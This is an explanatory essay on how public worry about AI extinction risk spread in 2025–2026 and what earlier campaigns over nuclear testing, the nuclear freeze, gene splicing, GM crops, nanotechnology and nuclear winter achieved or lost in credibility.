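The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "availability cascade" for a process in which repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. Lichtenberg applies the term to Coxon's post and adds a related idea, the information cascade, in which people stop weighing their own judgement because so many others appear to have made up their minds. The trigger is often trivial, such as a chance early push from an algorithm or a few large accounts. A cascade spreads false claims just as easily as true ones, so 100 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

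This explains the attention better than anything else. Coxon's argument was not new, and he was far less eminent than Hinton, yet his post was seen at least 16 times as often as Leike's. The explanation works much less well for opinion. By 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, but Reuters's measure of negative feeling had risen by only those three points. Either the cascade mostly reached people who already agreed with the message, or it made existing worries easier to admit.

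Cascades also tend to subside once the news moves on, and the polls can't yet show whether this one did. In the AP-NORC survey published on 8 October, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That figure is high, but the survey's question differs from those asked in September, as does the ABC poll's. In 2024, the year after the letters, concern about extinction fell to its lowest point in the series, which is not encouraging for the campaigners.

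80,000 Hours welcomes what it calls a "huge cascading shift" and hopes to keep it going. It asks readers to tell friends and colleagues about their fears, arguing that people learn which views are reasonable from those they trust. It also claims that someone is running bot farms to make unregulated AI look popular, though it admits it doesn't know who. Urging people to say what they think is more honest than running bots, but a listener who hears the same worry from five friends should still ask whether they reached it separately or all saw the same post.

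These explanations are more convincing in combination. Many Americans had soured on AI by mid-2025, more over jobs and daily life than over extinction. The attack and the insiders then gave them a reason to take the risk of extinction seriously, and one widely shared post brought it to their attention all at once. The campaigners seem to have had the least effect on the public mood and the most on what politicians said about it.

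### From concern to policy

Governments acted fastest on data centres, where voters wanted something specific and local officials could grant it. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That summer, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, moved to pause or restrict construction, though both had previously welcomed the industry.

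The political response to extinction risk was mostly talk. Within days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", which a Republican senator would have been unlikely to say in 2023. Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. But Reuters noted in its report on the September poll that little federal action had followed, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

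Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, announced on 19 September that he would create an "AI force". Later that month he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. By October 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Low expectations may have protected him somewhat, since two thirds of Americans already doubted in May that federal policy would ensure AI was used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

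In Europe, Ursula von der Leyen backed a more cautious approach to the most powerful models. She promised the European Parliament discussions with the leading laboratories and cooperation with other governments on testing and early warning. About half the people Politico polled in each of three large EU countries wanted a pause, but she did not promise one.

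## What did campaigns over nuclear weapons, gene splicing and modified crops achieve?

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans worried about AI, but their government had done little about it. Campaigners who warned about hydrogen bombs, gene splicing and modified crops once faced the same combination of public worry and little regulation. Governments eventually restricted all three technologies in some way, but historians disagree about how much of this the campaigners caused. Many scientists now think the warnings about gene splicing and modified crops exaggerated the danger.

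### The campaign against nuclear tests

In 1945, scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb were among the first to warn about it, but their hopes for international control faded as the Cold War set in. The philosopher Bertrand Russell revived the warning on 23 December 1954 with a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", about what a war with hydrogen bombs would do. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, Russell thought the next step should be an authoritative statement of scientific opinion.

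Albert Einstein signed the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* shortly before he died in April 1955, and Bertrand Russell presented it to the press in London on 9 July. The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) urged governments to settle their conflicts peacefully and called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to assess the danger. Nine other scientists signed it, and like the Center for AI Safety's sentence in 2023, it relied on the authority of its signatories. The conference it called for met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and grew into a permanent organisation, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). This gave scientists from both sides of the Cold War a place to discuss arms control in private.

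Russell had a large audience partly because of an accident nine months before his talk. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The blast was far more powerful than the bomb's designers expected, and fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The National Park Service describes a worldwide backlash against atmospheric testing. Within five weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

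Fallout gave campaigners a harm that was already happening, and parents could imagine radioactive milk more easily than nuclear war. In St Louis, dentists, librarians and schools helped collect 300,000 baby teeth between 1958 and 1970. Scientists found that the teeth contained more strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, after periods of heavy testing. *Nuclear Protest Movements* describes the startling advertisements of the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which was founded in 1957 and attracted some 25,000 members. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling released a petition for a test ban, signed by 11,000 scientists from 49 countries.

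The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. On 5 August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The National Security Archive (2003) calls it a public health success, although France and China went on testing in the air for years. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after signing it than before. OpEdNews (2023) argues that popular pressure to end testing fell once fallout was no longer a major worry. By helping to end the harm that frightened people most, the campaigners lost much of their support for ending the arms race. Mikhail Samin fears a similar outcome for AI, in which a law against nearer harms satisfies legislators but leaves the larger danger in place.

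The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* credits evidence such as the baby teeth with convincing leaders to sign the test ban. The group is itself an advocate, and its account omits facts that complicate this claim. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted a ban on atmospheric tests once his scientists had shown that they could improve their weapons by testing underground. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both governments.

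Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues that public pressure was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit nuclear weapons over six decades, including the 1963 treaty. At the event described in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, the historian David Patterson replied that the movement was only one of several important influences, because most leaders were fairly pragmatic about nuclear policy.

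Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, makes a narrower claim that fits the evidence better. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own proposals, such as "Atoms for Peace". Protest at home and abroad made his officials realise that talks would have to deal with testing first. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the details. Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, was an exception. He carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963 and helped write the conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave shortly before the final talks.

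### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups were already asking the United States to stop some of this alone. She told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both countries to stop.

In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner describes how carefully the freeze campaign's organisers courted the political mainstream. They turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St Louis. Members took the proposal to town meetings, churches and trade unions. It first appeared on a ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980 and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, notes that the same districts chose Ronald Reagan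 for president on the same day. He thinks it helped that the proposal made demands of both the United States and the Soviet Union, so opponents could not dismiss it as pro-Soviet.

The nuclear freeze campaign grew from fear of Reagan's weapons programme, of a plan to station new American missiles in Europe, and of officials who talked about fighting a limited nuclear war, not from an accident like Castle Bravo. In September 1981, 70 per cent of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was a real possibility. On 12 June 1982, an estimated 750,000 to a million people marched to Central Park in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in American history. That year voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum, and support averaged 72 per cent across five polls in 1983.

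Yet the two governments never agreed to a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in May 1983, after amendments had muddled its wording, and the Senate rejected a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the election heavily. Press coverage had already fallen off, and the movement dwindled. Its crowds had been thousands of times bigger than PauseAI's largest march, which drew a few hundred people, so even protests of that size don't guarantee a halt.

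Wittner still thinks the campaign had achieved its goals by the early 1990s, when both countries had cut their arsenals and stopped testing. But by then Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow, and the Soviet Union was collapsing. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, objects that Wittner gives the movement too much credit for ending the arms race, because the movement had lost its force before Reagan's second term. He also complains that former members have written much of the movement's history. Knopf took part in the movement as a student, and Cortright says he is one of the writers who believe it changed policy.

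White House papers show how Reagan's staff tried to weaken the nuclear freeze campaign. They hoped to separate Catholic bishops from secular peace activists by talking about abortion, a "public relations goldmine" according to one document. They expected evangelical Christians to oppose the freeze, but evangelicals, like other Americans, supported it by about three to one. Reagan also tried to discredit the campaign by claiming that foreign agents had helped start it. The FBI found no evidence that Moscow controlled it.

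Peterson concludes that Reagan saw the freeze as a problem for his re-election rather than for his foreign policy, and that the arms build-up continued regardless. The freeze could still have affected policy, because a president can change course to solve an electoral problem. In April 1982, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Knopf finds that Reagan's administration also entered talks with the Soviet Union earlier than it had intended. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes the conservative organiser Terry Dolan complaining that the peace movement "has co-opted the administration", though Wittner thinks Dolan exaggerated.

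In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own medium-range missiles. Stan Riveles, a former American arms negotiator, said at the Wilson Center event that this "zero option" was a ploy to win over the public, and that officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse. It did, and the American missiles arrived in 1983. Gorbachev later accepted much the same terms, and the two countries signed a treaty in 1987. Public opposition had given Reagan a reason to make an offer that a later Soviet leader could accept, though protesters had not written the proposal.

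Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of Western scientists, doctors and anti-war groups. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* uses Russian archives and interviews to trace this influence, which other observers consider negligible. Gorbachev had reasons to flatter his Western visitors, but he also stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States.

In his doctoral thesis, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, Knopf identified four ways campaigns over nuclear weapons can work: they can create electoral pressure, break up agreement among political elites, supply ideas that some officials find useful, or give a foreign government an opening for public diplomacy. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) then used statistics to test what made the United States willing to enter strategic arms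 talks during the Cold War, and found that protest was a significant influence. He had few such decisions to analyse, so the result is more convincing alongside his case studies than alone.

### A pause that scientists imposed on themselves

Recombinant DNA is made by cutting a gene out of one organism and joining it to DNA from another, often in a bacterium that then copies it. The first warning came from a biologist in the field, Robert Pollack. In 1971 he learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

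Two years later, other researchers showed that the technique was becoming easy. That summer, scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers and, by a much narrower margin, to publish their letter. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published another letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would insert genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

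About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how gene-splicing research should proceed. They agreed to resume most of it, with stricter safeguards for potentially more dangerous experiments. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few would stay off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into binding conditions for its grants in June 1976.

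The public joined in only after this, and no accident had prompted it. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a local newspaper. The city council held crowded hearings in June and July 1976, where Harvard biologists argued on both sides. George Wald, a Nobel laureate, opposed the laboratory. Vellucci enjoyed a fight with Harvard and talked publicly about monsters, but the council responded soberly, asking for a three-month pause in the riskier work and appointing a board of residents to examine the question.

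The board's members included a nurse and a man who sold heating oil, and none was a molecular biologist. They questioned experts from both sides for months. In January 1977 they recommended that the gene-splicing research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the national ones, and the city council made this law. Many biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, so the rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

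The scientists themselves were responsible for most of the restraint. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, their leaders knew one another, and a single agency paid for much of the American work. Berg and his fellow signatories could also make the sacrifice they were asking for, whereas most people who signed the 2023 pause letter had no large AI model to stop training. Berg's group also asked only for a delay of a few kinds of experiment until a meeting it was already planning.

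The residents of Cambridge had less effect on the science, but their board is good evidence that ordinary people can follow a technical argument about an unfamiliar danger, which some AI safety advocates have doubted. The board was a small group with enough time and with experts to question. Those conditions are much easier to arrange for a city board than for a national electorate.

Critics of Asilomar point out that its organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, which made agreement easier. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use gene splicing, and no voluntary code among academics could have stopped it.

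Within a few years most biologists had decided that the original fears were exaggerated. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, and nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the experiments that worried Berg. Watson came to regret signing the letter. The precautions may have contributed to the good safety record, but the record stayed good after most of them had ended.

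### How Europe turned against modified crops

The early opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops were mostly environmentalists. In the 1980s the German Greens and Britain's Green Alliance questioned whether the crops were safe and asked for regulation, but hardly anyone listened. In the mid-1980s most Europeans didn't know what genetic modification was, and there were essentially no rules on it before 1990.

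Opponents of modified crops eventually reached the public through newspapers, using stunts and simple slogans. Protesters dressed as superheroes occupied Monsanto's offices, and others stripped at a World Food Summit. They called the crops "Frankenfoods" and the company "Monsatan". The protests were small, and none in the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people.

Concern about GM food in Europe rose sharply after three pieces of news. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef. Modified crops began arriving from America the same year, and in February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with modified soya, but it had shown many Europeans that officials could be wrong about food safety. Dolly was also unrelated, but made it seem that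 biologists could now do things once thought impossible. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

From 1997, several countries banned modified crops that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth and others pressed supermarkets, and the British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. Other large chains followed by spring 1999. That June, five governments said they would block any new approval. The EU never formally voted for a moratorium, but it then approved no new modified crops for several years and tightened its labelling rules. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Europe still imports a good deal of modified produce, much of it for animal feed.

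American campaigners won less than their European counterparts. They persuaded some food companies to refuse modified potatoes, and Monsanto shelved its modified wheat in 2004 because farmers feared losing export customers. But American farmers kept planting modified maize and soya on a very large scale. Opponents in Europe could win by persuading one national government at a time, and a few governments could hold up a decision for the whole European Union. Green parties also sat in the French and German governments. In the United States, federal agencies made the important decisions, and they treated modified foods much like any others.

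Mad cow disease had also damaged trust in food regulators far more in Europe than in America. American regulators were stricter than European ones on many hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, so a general European preference for caution explains less than one might think.

The companies lost in Europe even though they had money to spend. Monsanto spent $5 million on one advertising campaign there in 1998, but GM food offered shoppers almost nothing they wanted. It was slightly cheaper to produce and tasted the same, so a supermarket could drop it without annoying anyone. The same people were much more favourable to genetic engineering when it was used to produce medicines.

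Opponents also destroyed experimental crops, often at night and without telling the press. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Crop destruction made trials more expensive, but companies also had less reason to test plants they could no longer expect to sell.

The campaigners' effect is hard to separate from that of mad cow disease, because organisations stepped up their protests just as the news turned against the crops. America is a rough comparison because it had similar crops and some of the same campaign groups but no food scandal on that scale. This suggests that campaigning alone would not have been enough. But diseased cattle had no obvious connection to modified soya, and organisations that had opposed the crops for a decade were ready to suggest one.

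### What one researcher concluded for AI protest

In 2023 a researcher on an Existential Risk Alliance summer programme used this history to study whether protests could bring about a US pause in AI development. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians of the subject. In a companion study he spent two to four hours on each of several other cases. He chose technologies that powerful companies or governments had wanted, that people had opposed for reasons like those of AI campaigners, and that were later restrained. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests himself.

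For each case he estimated how much protest had raised the probability of the outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards the nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
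| National bans on ozone-destroying gases, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

These are one person's judgements after a little reading on each case, and he described them as uncertain. A reader also found a mistake in his method, which he corrected. He had first defined the effect of protest as 100 per cent minus the chance of the same outcome without it, which assumes that protest made the outcome certain. If a ban had a 40 per cent chance without protest and a 60 per cent chance with it, protest added 20 percentage points, but the original formula would give 60.

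He concluded that protests were unlikely to win a pause soon, mainly because no party in power wanted one. He was more hopeful about indirect effects, such as making milder rules easier to propose and corporate lobbying harder to hide. He advised campaigners to talk less about probabilities of doom and more about injustices by particular companies, because people rarely march against a risk that is nobody's fault. He recommended an alliance with artists, whose work the companies had used for training, and advised against sabotaging the supply of computer chips. He thought campaigners might consider peacefully disrupting prominent AI events, though this could alienate safety researchers inside the companies, whereas opponents of GM crops had no allies inside Monsanto to alienate.

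Some of his reasons for optimism no longer hold. He believed that biotechnology companies had lobbied harder than AI companies did in 2023. By his figures, biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, which is less than $30 million a year. Leading the Future alone spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. The alliance with artists has also disappointed the PauseAI organiser who tried it.

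AI campaigners now have some of the political allies they lacked. Members of the American and British legislatures have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but neither government supports the bills, whereas Europe's opponents of GM crops had sympathetic ministers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The researcher selected only technologies that somebody had restrained, so his studies cannot show how often protest works. He would also have needed the campaigns that failed, which people tend to forget. The American campaign against GM crops failed, and so did the nuclear freeze campaign if judged only by its actual demand. A reader pointed out that successes can be overlooked too, because a technology nobody built can look in hindsight as if it never had a future. For example, environmental groups helped persuade the Senate to stop paying for a supersonic airliner in 1971, but people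 now mostly remember the aircraft as too expensive and too difficult to build. Nobody has a complete list of either kind of case, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

In several successful campaigns, the people who gave something up had a fairly good substitute. The nuclear powers could test underground, biologists could use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, and supermarkets could sell ordinary soya. AI campaigners also offer a substitute, specialised systems for science and medicine. These may be enough for a hospital, but they will not satisfy a company that has raised billions of dollars to build a system that can do almost any job. One critic of comparing AI with these earlier cases thought that politicians saw it as more like the railways, a technology no country could do without.

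Governments have occasionally limited even weapons they considered vital. Protesters in Kazakhstan forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. After independence, Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, though American money and technical help were at least as important to that decision as the protests. Sweden abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in 1968 partly because public opinion had turned against it, but also because its leaders doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone. Neither country was in a close race with an equal rival, whereas American and Chinese AI developers believe they are in one.

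Timing is another difference. People organised against nuclear weapons after seeing them destroy two cities, and against GM crops that were already on sale, whereas those who fear superintelligence think that waiting for its first use would be too late. The closest precedent for acting this early is the opposition to a Harvard experiment that would have been a small first step towards cooling the planet with particles that reflect sunlight. The researchers put off a test flight in Sweden in 2021, weeks after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people. But a university that depends on its reputation is much easier to stop than a company with investors.

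The campaign against GM crops was probably the most effective of the three, and its claims about health have held up worst. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no sign that eating modified crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. Several of the researcher's readers were uneasy about learning from a movement that most plant scientists think was mistaken, and he agreed that Europe had regulated the crops too heavily. Some opponents objected to corporate control of seeds, an issue that safety tests cannot settle, but many shoppers avoided GM food because they thought it might hurt them.

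Campaigners can therefore make a fear respectable and get it written into law even if it isn't well founded. One reader suggested counting how many protest movements had turned out to be right. He thought opponents of fossil fuels were right and opponents of nuclear power and GM crops were wrong. He doubted that even a poor overall record would change his mind about AI, because he found the direct arguments for the danger so strong, but opponents of GM crops presumably found their own arguments just as strong.

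The researcher replied that many AI protesters are AI researchers, so the scientists who built the atomic bomb and then warned about it are a better comparison than Greenpeace. This expertise sets them apart from the campaign over crops and makes their warning harder to dismiss. But the biologists who asked for a pause in gene splicing in 1974 were also leading experts in the field, and most of them later decided they had overestimated the danger.

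## How did earlier warnings lose credibility or become partisan?

The biologists who asked for a pause in gene splicing kept their reputations even after they changed their minds. People who warned about nanotechnology, nuclear winter and climate change had a harder time. Leading nanotechnology researchers disowned Eric Drexler, who had made their field famous. Many scientists turned against Carl Sagan, America's best-known astronomer, over his warnings about nuclear winter. Republicans came to doubt climate science while the evidence for it grew stronger.

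### Grey goo

K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", machines that would build things by putting molecules in exactly the right place. They could make almost anything, including more assemblers, without pollution. In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", he warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines were basic threats to life on Earth. If assemblers escaped and could feed on whatever they found, they might multiply until they had consumed the environment. This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

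Drexler thought the technology was inevitable, and that the danger of abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies essential. Some AI companies now defend their own work in much the same way. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. According to Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, he raised the possibility that scientists should voluntarily give up some lines of research. Joy traced his unease to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that nobody could prevent these technologies and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the right answer.

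Meanwhile, governments were beginning to spend heavily on nanotechnology research that had little to do with assemblers. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, had spent a decade arguing for a national programme of such research. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that Smalley thought talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. He also had scientific objections to assemblers, which he and Drexler debated in four open letters.

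Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat and too sticky to work. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in living cells, manage without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said his machines would not contain enzymes either, but would be miniature factories in which computers and conveyors brought molecules together at precise points. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction.

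Drexler also wrote that these factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", but Smalley still ended by attacking "the self-replicating mechanical nanobot of your dreams". He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and read 30 of their essays, titled "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Nearly half the essays took self-replicating nanobots for granted, and most of the children were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Given the essay title, these children were probably not typical.

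The New Atlantis, which was sympathetic to Drexler, said that he and Smalley had talked past each other and that Smalley had fallen back on emotion. It also criticised Mark Modzelewski, the head of a nanotechnology trade group, for dismissing Drexler's ideas as "fantasies" when politicians believed they were investing in something like them. Researchers and companies could therefore benefit from the excitement Drexler had created while rejecting his warnings. So many people were using his term "nanotechnology" for other work that he renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing".

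Smalley's interest in funding doesn't make his chemistry wrong. But a government worried about runaway machines might also have cut spending on better coatings and batteries, which gave other researchers a reason to distance themselves from Drexler whether or not they understood the chemistry.

### What survived the prince's headlines

In 2003 Prince Charles voiced concern about nanotechnology, and British newspapers ran banner headlines about self-replicating robots turning the planet into grey goo, according to Physics World. Highfield, a science journalist writing in the Spectator, called one of the ideas behind the alarm "entirely potty" and found it depressing that the prince had listened to a man who seemed to oppose scientific developments reflexively. Charles wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe in the scenario. He was worried about an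 unforeseen disaster like thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, but this comparison set off another round of scare stories.

By then the British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the subject. At a workshop for the study, many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. But some experts worried that nanotubes and other tiny particles might harm people in unpredictable ways, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003).

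The Royal Society's final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), mainly called for public debate, immediate research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, and rules to control exposure to them. It left grey goo to an annex, which reported seeing no evidence in the scientific literature that such self-replicating machines were possible.

Nanoparticles, unlike assemblers, already existed, so a laboratory could test them and a regulator could limit how much of them workers breathed in. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big companies, claimed that the science minister had commissioned the study to "park" a controversy but had instead vindicated the people raising concerns. If so, the headlines about grey goo helped bring about research on a different danger by adding to that controversy.

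Hopes for Drexler's technology outlasted fears about it. In August 2004, *The future of nanotechnology* in Physics World called visions of grey goo "probably wide of the mark" but said "radical nanotechnology" could still bring society great benefits.

### The same facts, opposite conclusions

Many researchers hoped that people would become more comfortable with nanotechnology as they learned about it, an expectation that *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) calls the "familiarity hypothesis". Few Americans claimed to know much about nanotechnology, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Dan Kahan, the Yale professor behind the later experiment with skin cream and handguns, and several colleagues tested the hypothesis on about 1,850 Americans.

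In a study of opinions about nanotechnology, one group read balanced information about its risks and benefits, and another group gave their opinions without it. About 80 per cent of participants had previously heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2009). Kahan and his colleagues attribute these opinions to a quick emotional reaction.

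Participants drew different conclusions from the same text depending on their values, and the information did not make them more favourable overall. Those with egalitarian or communitarian values, who tend to blame industry for inequality and environmental damage, mostly saw more risk than benefit, while those who admired commerce were more positive. Kahan thought earlier pollsters had confused cause with effect. He said in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that people who already liked technology were the first to read about it, so familiarity had not made them favourable.

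This experiment makes it harder to blame campaigners for every political split, because the participants divided after reading a neutral text about a subject on which neither party had a well-known position. But they answered soon after reading a single text, and the division never became a real political conflict, because neither party took up nanotechnology as a cause. Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did until 2024, which is not what one would expect from Kahan's result, and Democrats have since become the more worried party.

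### Sagan's ghost story

Carl Sagan had far more public authority than Drexler. He had won a Pulitzer Prize and presented *Cosmos*, a hugely popular television series about science. On 30 October 1983 he used that fame to publicise a new result in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement that reached more than ten million people. He wrote that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could block the sun, freeze the land and destroy harvests worldwide. The next day he told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished this were only "a ghost story", according to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*.

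The scientific paper appeared in Science on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the magazine article. Sagan wrote it with Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, who had done most of the research. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* says they found that average temperatures could drop by 15 to 25 °C. The paper's own summary described more severe cold, with land temperatures reaching −15 to −25 °C. In Science that month, Sagan and other researchers wrote that they could not exclude the extinction of humanity.

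Sagan went to the public first because he thought a scientific paper would not be enough. Some officials in the Reagan administration believed the United States could win a nuclear war, or at least survive one. The freeze movement had already drawn huge crowds, but its supporters mostly feared blast and radiation. Alan Robock, a climate scientist, told Science Friday that nobody had previously looked at the indirect effects of nuclear war.

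Critics could easily object to this order of publication, because other scientists read about the conclusion before they could check the calculations. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account in a libertarian magazine, points out that the organisers of the Washington conference had hired a public relations firm in April. Sagan also argued for policy in the Parade article, *Nuclear Winter* (1983). He noted that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more, and concluded that the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed to deter each other. He may have been right, but his argument gave readers who disagreed about deterrence a reason to doubt the climate research too.

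Many scientists resented Sagan for using his fame to campaign. Newspapers and politicians treated him as almost the sole author of the idea, so people debated his long hair, confident manner and well-known opposition to the arms race along with the idea itself. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley joked that Sagan was so arrogant that people might confuse him with Buckley.

Yet Sagan's colleagues needed his fame. Three of them worked at a NASA research centre whose director feared angering the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections to the work. A less famous scientist might have attracted less hostility but failed to get the paper out. The Pentagon responded more calmly than Sagan's personal critics, telling Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible but that this supported its existing plans, including missile defence.

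Supporters of missile defence had a particular reason to oppose the nuclear winter theory, because if even a small nuclear war could freeze the planet, a shield that let some missiles through would not save anyone. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and now promoted the shield, argued against Sagan before Congress. Smithsonian magazine faults both men for exaggeration, Teller about Soviet strength and Sagan about nuclear winter. In 1984 other hawkish scientists founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news organisations to "balance" criticism of missile defence with favourable views.

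### From winter to autumn

The first estimates of the cooling in a nuclear winter were too high, or at least stated too confidently. Turco, Sagan and their colleagues had used a simple model that ignored the oceans, which store heat and would reduce the cooling. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported milder results from a more detailed model and judged the most apocalyptic outcome extremely unlikely. People began to talk about "nuclear autumn", a phrase the journalist Andrew Revkin repeats in WNYC's *How the Threat of Nuclear Winter Changed the Cold War*.

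Sagan damaged his credibility in 1991, during the Gulf War. He warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt harvests in Asia. Iraqi troops did set the wells on fire, but little of the smoke rose that high and Asia's harvests weren't disrupted. Sagan later admitted the mistake. His error didn't disprove nuclear winter, which involves burning cities and much more smoke, but his critics could now point to a failed prediction.

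Some later research on nuclear winter moved back towards the original warning. In 2007 Robock and two colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate a war with most of the world's nuclear weapons. They found an average global cooling of seven or eight degrees that lasted for years, enough to ruin agriculture in many countries. Toon, one of the original five authors, has studied smaller nuclear wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. Researchers are still uncertain how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere.

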